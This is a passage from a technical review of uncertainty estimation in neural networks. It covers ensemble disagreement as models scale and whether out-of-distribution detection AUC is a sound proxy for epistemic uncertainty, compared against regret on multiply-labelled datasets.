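*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) offers another partial explanation. It shows that when a small ensemble is very confident, epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, can make up only a small share of the total. Suppose four of five members are certain that an image is a 4, and the fifth gives "9" a probability of $s$. The paper proves that, with two classes, this arrangement gives the largest possible epistemic share for any total uncertainty low enough for it to reach.

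| Fifth member's probability of "9" | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 22% |

Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, which moves them down the table. Adding ensemble members loosens the limit. With ten members and $s = 0.01$, the share is 29%.

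To test this on trained networks, Christensen and colleagues used ensembles of EfficientNets, image networks with 4 to 41 million parameters. They trained them on seven classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and used the other three as OOD data. As the networks grew, the epistemic share fell to about 20%, but accuracy and AUC improved. The average entropy of the individual members often detected the unseen classes better than mutual information did. Christensen and colleagues say the limit on confident ensembles is only one cause of the falling share.

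These experiments suggest that less disagreement does little harm to detection when a large image network has plenty of training data, but can do serious harm when data are scarce. Even when the AUC does not fall, a threshold chosen for a small network may flag almost nothing with a larger one, so developers who upgrade need to choose a new threshold.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of graph networks, which make predictions about connected data such as road systems, barely disagree even at standard sizes. Covariate shift increased the networks' errors, but using an ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%. On PEMS, a collection of traffic measurements, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss, so what the ensemble had learned did not justify its agreement there.

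### Language models and pretrained networks

Disagreement between ensemble members also falls as language models grow, though slowly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much lower an ensemble's loss is than the average loss of its members. This gap grows with disagreement and is zero when all members agree. Across several model families, it fell as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. By this measure, ensembles of models ten times as large therefore have about 63% to 83% as much disagreement.

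The error that the members share fell faster than their disagreement, with exponents of about 0.17 to 0.33. In one family, the exponents were 0.162 for disagreement and 0.240 for shared error. If disagreement accounted for 20% of the avoidable error in a small model of that family, it would account for about 26% in a model 100 times as large. This evidence suggests that members of an ensemble disagree less as models grow, but that their disagreement makes up a larger share of the remaining avoidable error. The shared error is hard to measure because nobody knows exactly how predictable text is, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to estimate the lowest possible loss.

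In tests on specialised material, including chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, disagreement was higher than on ordinary web text and still fell roughly as a power of model size. A detector needs disagreement to be higher on out-of-distribution text, but an average difference doesn't show how well the scores separate individual passages.

Training a large model several times is usually too expensive, so developers often start all the members of an ensemble from one pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members disagree less the more of their training they share, but this doesn't necessarily make detection worse. Turkoglu and colleagues adapted a small pretrained image network to CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and scored inputs by their top softmax probability. Each ensemble had four members.

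| Method | Accuracy | AUC | False-positive rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82.1% | 0.766 | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 85.4% | 0.792 | 78.0% |
| Singular-value ensemble | 85.6% | 0.816 | 66.8% |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 88.2% | 0.828 | 64.3% |

The two ensembles that share most of their weights detected out-of-distribution inputs better than the deep ensemble. LoRA-Ensemble was also the most accurate, which probably helped, because this score tends to improve with accuracy and doesn't measure disagreement directly. But the singular-value ensemble had almost the same accuracy as the deep ensemble and still had a higher AUC.

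SNGP doesn't rely on disagreement between trained networks, so it avoids this problem, but depth weakens its guarantee about distances. A distance can shrink to 31% of its original value after 11 blocks and to 0.5% after 50 if each residual branch has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Turkoglu and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Ulmer and colleagues as evidence that SNGP is hard to adapt to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and does poorly on sequence tasks. But SNGP worked well with BERT, a transformer, in Liu and colleagues' test on users' requests, so the difficulty may depend on the task and on how developers apply the normalisation.

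## Does a high AUC show that epistemic uncertainty is estimated well?

Researchers mostly use OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning starts from an argument with two premises:

1. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty is high where the model lacks knowledge and low elsewhere.
2. The model lacks knowledge on OOD inputs and has it on ID inputs.
3. A good estimate is therefore higher on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, so it has a high AUC.

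Hofman and colleagues present the second premise as intuitive, calling an input from an unseen distribution "the prototypical case of ignorance". But using AUC as a benchmark requires the converse of the conclusion, that a high AUC implies a good estimate. This doesn't follow, because a score can separate two datasets for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

The second premise can also fail. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes the test as assuming that networks do well on data like their training set and badly on other data. It also notes that the OOD labels depend only on the task and the training data. The labels are therefore the same whether or not a particular network makes mistakes on the OOD inputs.

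For example, suppose a network trained on MNIST classifies every SEMEION digit correctly but confidently misclassifies 20% of the MNIST test digits. A score that depends only on scan style could separate the two collections with an AUC of 1. A score equal to the network's actual excess error would be zero on all SEMEION digits and on 80% of the MNIST digits, and higher on the remaining 20%. With ties counted as one half, its AUC would be 0.40.

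### The best possible detector

Paplhám and colleagues make the objection precise by comparing the ideal score for detection with the ideal score for epistemic uncertainty. Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ be the densities of ID and OOD inputs. The best detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933). It holds because flagging the inputs near $x$ adds false positives in proportion to $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and true positives in proportion to $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. For any limit on the false-positive rate, we therefore catch the most OOD inputs by flagging those with the highest ratio $p_{\text{ood}}(x)/p_{\text{id}}(x)$ first and continuing until we reach the limit. The same ordering is best for every limit, so no other score has a higher true-positive rate at any false-positive rate, or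 a higher AUC.

The ratio does not depend on labels, loss or predictions. If we relabel the MNIST digits as odd or even and train a new network, the best detector stays the same, although the new network may make quite different errors.

Paplhám and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, while the ratio does not. This difference need not change the AUC. In the straight-line example from the start, the posterior variance was 0.2 at the centre of five points and 10.2 at $x = 10$. With a thousand observations at each point, the variances fall to 0.0002 and 0.0102, but their order, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. The objection holds only if the two ideal scores rank inputs differently.

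### Regret as a reference

The alternative that Paplhám and colleagues propose is to test an estimate against the model's regret. Let $p$ be the true class probabilities at an input and $q$ the model's. The expected log loss then splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}_{\text{unavoidable}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}}_{\text{regret}}$$

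If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the unavoidable loss is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. If the image is certainly a cat and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, the unavoidable loss is zero and the regret is 0.60 nats.

If the posterior is exact, mutual information is the expected regret under log loss, as explained earlier, and posterior variance is the expected regret under squared loss. But the test uses the regret that actually occurred, and even exact Bayesian inference would not always rank inputs in that order. Suppose the errors at two inputs are independent and normal, with exact posterior variances of 1 and 4. The input with the smaller variance will still have the larger squared error about 30% of the time.

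Regret also depends on the loss. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier score. It is zero under the 0/1 loss, which counts only wrong labels, because the model still picks the most probable class.

### One curve, different scores

To compare the ideal scores directly, Paplhám and colleagues built a regression problem with one input between 0.01 and 1, in which they knew the true curve, the noise and the training density. It has three distinctive regions:

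- On the left, the curve oscillates quickly and there is little noise.
- Around 0.4, the density of training points drops to 2% of its surrounding level.
- On the right, the curve changes slowly but the noise is large. The noise variance is 0.0014 at $x = 0.1$ and 4.0 at $x = 1$.

They fitted a Bayesian regression to 50 points. Its features included those that generated the true curve, so the model could in principle represent that curve exactly. They then computed the ideal score for each task and marked the 20% of the input range where that score was highest.

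The score for total expected error marked the noisy region. The regret score marked the places where the fitted curve was wrong, and the detection score marked those where training data were sparse. The regret and detection regions overlapped in at most 35% of their combined area, so each shared at most 52% of its inputs with the other. Two regions that each contained a random fifth of the inputs would share about 20%.

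The example proves that the ideal scores can differ even when nothing is estimated badly. We can't infer from it how often they differ in practice, because Paplhám and colleagues designed the curve to separate the sources of difficulty.

### Detection and regret on real images

Computing regret on real images requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't provide. Paplhám and colleagues used datasets in which several people labelled each image, and treated the share of labels each class received as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. DCIC is a suite of eight datasets from areas such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains photographs of faces, each with several guesses of the subject's age.

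They tested fourteen uncertainty methods, and a fifteenth on DCIC, using each method's epistemic score for both tasks. For regret, they accepted the images with the lowest scores, measured their average regret, and averaged the result over every possible share of accepted images. They rescaled this average so that 0 corresponds to the best possible ordering of the images and 1 to a random ordering.

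For example, take four images with regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. If a score ranks them in that order, the average regret of the accepted images is 0 for one image, 0.05 for two, 0.1 for three and 0.3 for all four, and the rescaled area is 0. Swapping the middle two images raises the area to 0.07. Moving the image with a regret of 0.9 to second place instead raises it to 0.84, so the measure mainly penalises a score for missing large errors.

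The table shows the rank correlation between the methods' rankings in detection and in the regret test. The last column compares regret rankings from different training runs. For DCIC, the figures are medians over the five datasets where the regret ranking was stable.

| Dataset | Near-OOD detection and regret | Far-OOD detection and regret | Regret, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
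| DCIC | not tested | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, the methods' ranking in detection is almost unrelated to their ranking in the regret test. Unstable rankings can't explain this, because different runs gave very similar rankings and the near- and far-OOD rankings had a correlation of 0.92.

With fourteen methods, however, even a correlation of 0.5 is not significantly different from zero. If we treat the methods as a random sample, the observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.65. The 0.18 also depends on one method, NatPN, which came last in both tests. Without NatPN, the correlations on CIFAR-10H are −0.03 for near-OOD data and −0.20 for far-OOD data.

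Agreement is higher on APPA-REAL, but only for networks trained on the full spread of people's age guesses. When Paplhám and colleagues trained on a single age per photograph, the correlations fell from 0.64 and 0.47 to 0.17 and 0.02.

### Where ensembles, SNGP and DDU rank

The next table gives the ranks of three methods on CIFAR-10H, where 1 is best of fourteen.

| Method | Near-OOD detection | Far-OOD detection | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier score | Regret, 0/1 loss |
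|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| SNGP | 12 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

The deep ensemble detected near-OOD data better than SNGP, with an AUC of 0.902 against 0.816, but SNGP had the better regret area under log loss, at 0.370 against 0.478. Under the other two losses, the ensemble had the better regret area too. So whether AUC is misleading for comparing these two methods depends on which loss the user cares about.

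On DCIC, the odd one out was DDU. Averaged over the eight datasets, it had the best AUC, 0.921, but its regret area of 0.949 was fourteenth of fifteen and barely better than a random order. The deep ensemble was fifth in detection and third in regret, and SNGP was fourth and tenth. (These regret ranks are for log loss and networks trained on the full spread of labels.)

DDU's results fit the theory, because its feature density doesn't measure how wrong the prediction is. The contrast between AUC and regret area was greatest on MiceBone, one of the DCIC datasets, where DDU had the highest AUC (0.974) but the worst regret area (1.184). It therefore tended to rank images with large errors as safe. A variational network, which learns a separate normal distribution for each weight, had the lowest AUC (0.433) but the second-best regret area (0.323).

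### How good is the reference?

These results show that detection and regret reward different methods, but regret has problems of its own as a standard for epistemic uncertainty.

One problem is that regret rankings vary with the loss and can change with even small changes to the formula. On CIFAR-10H, the rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with each other, while near-OOD detection had a correlation of 0.53 with the 0/1 regret ranking. For the Brier score, dividing the remaining regret by the number of all images instead of accepted ones raised the regret ranking's correlation with far-OOD detection from 0.22 to 0.53.

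A more serious problem is that regret and total error rank the images in CIFAR-10H almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for a typical method. A score can therefore do well in the regret test by finding images with a high expected loss for any reason. For every one of the fourteen methods except DDU, the aleatoric estimate ranked images by log-loss regret slightly or clearly better than the epistemic estimate did. The method that did best in the regret test, an evidential network, had an area of 0.153 with its epistemic estimate and 0.152 with its aleatoric one, so its result doesn't show that it isolated epistemic uncertainty.

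Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that current datasets can rarely show whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. The separation is easier to test on two DCIC datasets, Pig and Treeversity#6, where regret and total error order the images differently. Detection and regret rankings had a correlation of 0.21 on Pig and 0.52 on Treeversity#6. These two results are too little evidence to say whether detection rankings match regret rankings more closely when regret is easier to distinguish from total error.

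The reference also includes errors that more data would not remove. It is based on a comparison with the best possible predictor, so it includes error caused by the architecture and the training procedure as well as by scarce data. The regret of a network too small to represent the right answer stays positive however many examples it is trained on.

The true probabilities are approximate as well. With two plausible classes, even a perfect model would appear to have an average regret of about 0.01 nats if there were fifty labels, and about 0.1 if there were five. People can also misread a small or blurred image in the same way, and the test would then penalise a network for getting it right. Paplhám and colleagues used one architecture per dataset and only three training runs, or five on APPA-REAL, so the ranks above may not hold for larger networks or other versions of the same methods.

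Active learning, the other common test, also doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty is estimated well. It measures how much a model improves when the score is used to choose which images to label. Rankings of methods by active learning and by regret had a correlation of 0.18 on CIFAR-10H and about zero on the other datasets. Even choosing images by their true regret worked worse than standard scores in 79 of 81 comparisons on DCIC. Labeling an image with high regret may do little to improve the network's predictions on other images.

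### Do supervised networks answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) starts from the same mismatch but draws a conclusion about detectors rather than tests. A network trained only to classify ID data can be used to check whether an input has unusual features or leads to an unconfident prediction, but a detector has to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the detector makes unavoidable errors when the answers to these questions differ.

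For detectors based on features, they identify two causes. The features may not separate OOD from ID inputs at all, as in feature collapse. Even if the features do separate them, only a few may be useful, and which ones are useful depends on the OOD data.

To illustrate the second problem, suppose a network has two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. One OOD set shifts the first feature by 3, and another shifts the second by 3. A score that uses only the first feature has an AUC of 0.98 on the first set and 0.50 on the second. The sum of the two features has an AUC of 0.93 on both. Without OOD examples, we can't know which score to prefer.

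APPA-REAL's near-OOD set consists of drawings, dolls and animals that a face detector mistook for human faces. The fourteen methods' epistemic scores had AUCs between 0.480 and 0.675. A simple classifier trained on the same features, with examples from both the in-distribution and near-OOD sets, reached 0.983. The features therefore contained enough information to separate the two sets, but the uncertainty scores captured little of it.

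However, that classifier wasn't estimating ignorance about age. It also separated APPA-REAL from ordinary photographs of human faces in the same web collection, with an AUC of 0.936, even though those faces have an age that the network could guess. Much of the near-perfect detection must therefore come from the style of the images, which supports the objection that a high AUC may have little to do with epistemic uncertainty.

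### The case for keeping the test

Detection is still useful for noticing that a camera has been replaced or a new species has appeared, and the AUC on similar shifts is direct evidence of how well a detector does this. The objection applies only when researchers use the AUC to support a wider claim about epistemic uncertainty.

Out-of-distribution detection also has a practical defence as a test. Wang and colleagues point out that some task has to stand in for the true epistemic uncertainty. Measuring regret requires repeated labels, which few datasets have. Synthetic problems with known answers avoid this difficulty, but their results may not carry over to photographs.

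The regret test also leaves out the unfamiliar inputs for which many people want epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on ID test images. They could not have measured it on most of their OOD images, because a picture of a house number has no correct probabilities over animals and vehicles. The low correlations are therefore between how well a method orders familiar images and how well it separates them from unfamiliar ones. A method may be good at one and bad at the other without either test being wrong. For a user worried about unfamiliar inputs, detection measures part of the problem that this version of the regret test can't measure.

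The remaining argument is that a low AUC is more informative than a high one. If a good estimate must have a high AUC, then a low AUC counts against the estimate, even though a high one doesn't confirm it. As an invented example, suppose half of all methods estimate epistemic uncertainty well, and 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones pass a detection test. A method that passes then has a 60% chance of being good, up slightly from 50%, while a method that fails has a 20% chance.

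NatPN's AUCs on CIFAR-10H were 0.256 and 0.219, far below chance, and its regret area of 1.858 was also much worse than random. But the variational network on MiceBone had a good regret area despite an AUC of 0.433, so poor detection alone is not enough reason to reject a method meant to find errors on familiar images.

A low AUC counts against an estimate only if the model lacks knowledge of the OOD inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a near-OOD benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Correcting the benchmark raised the detector's AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.
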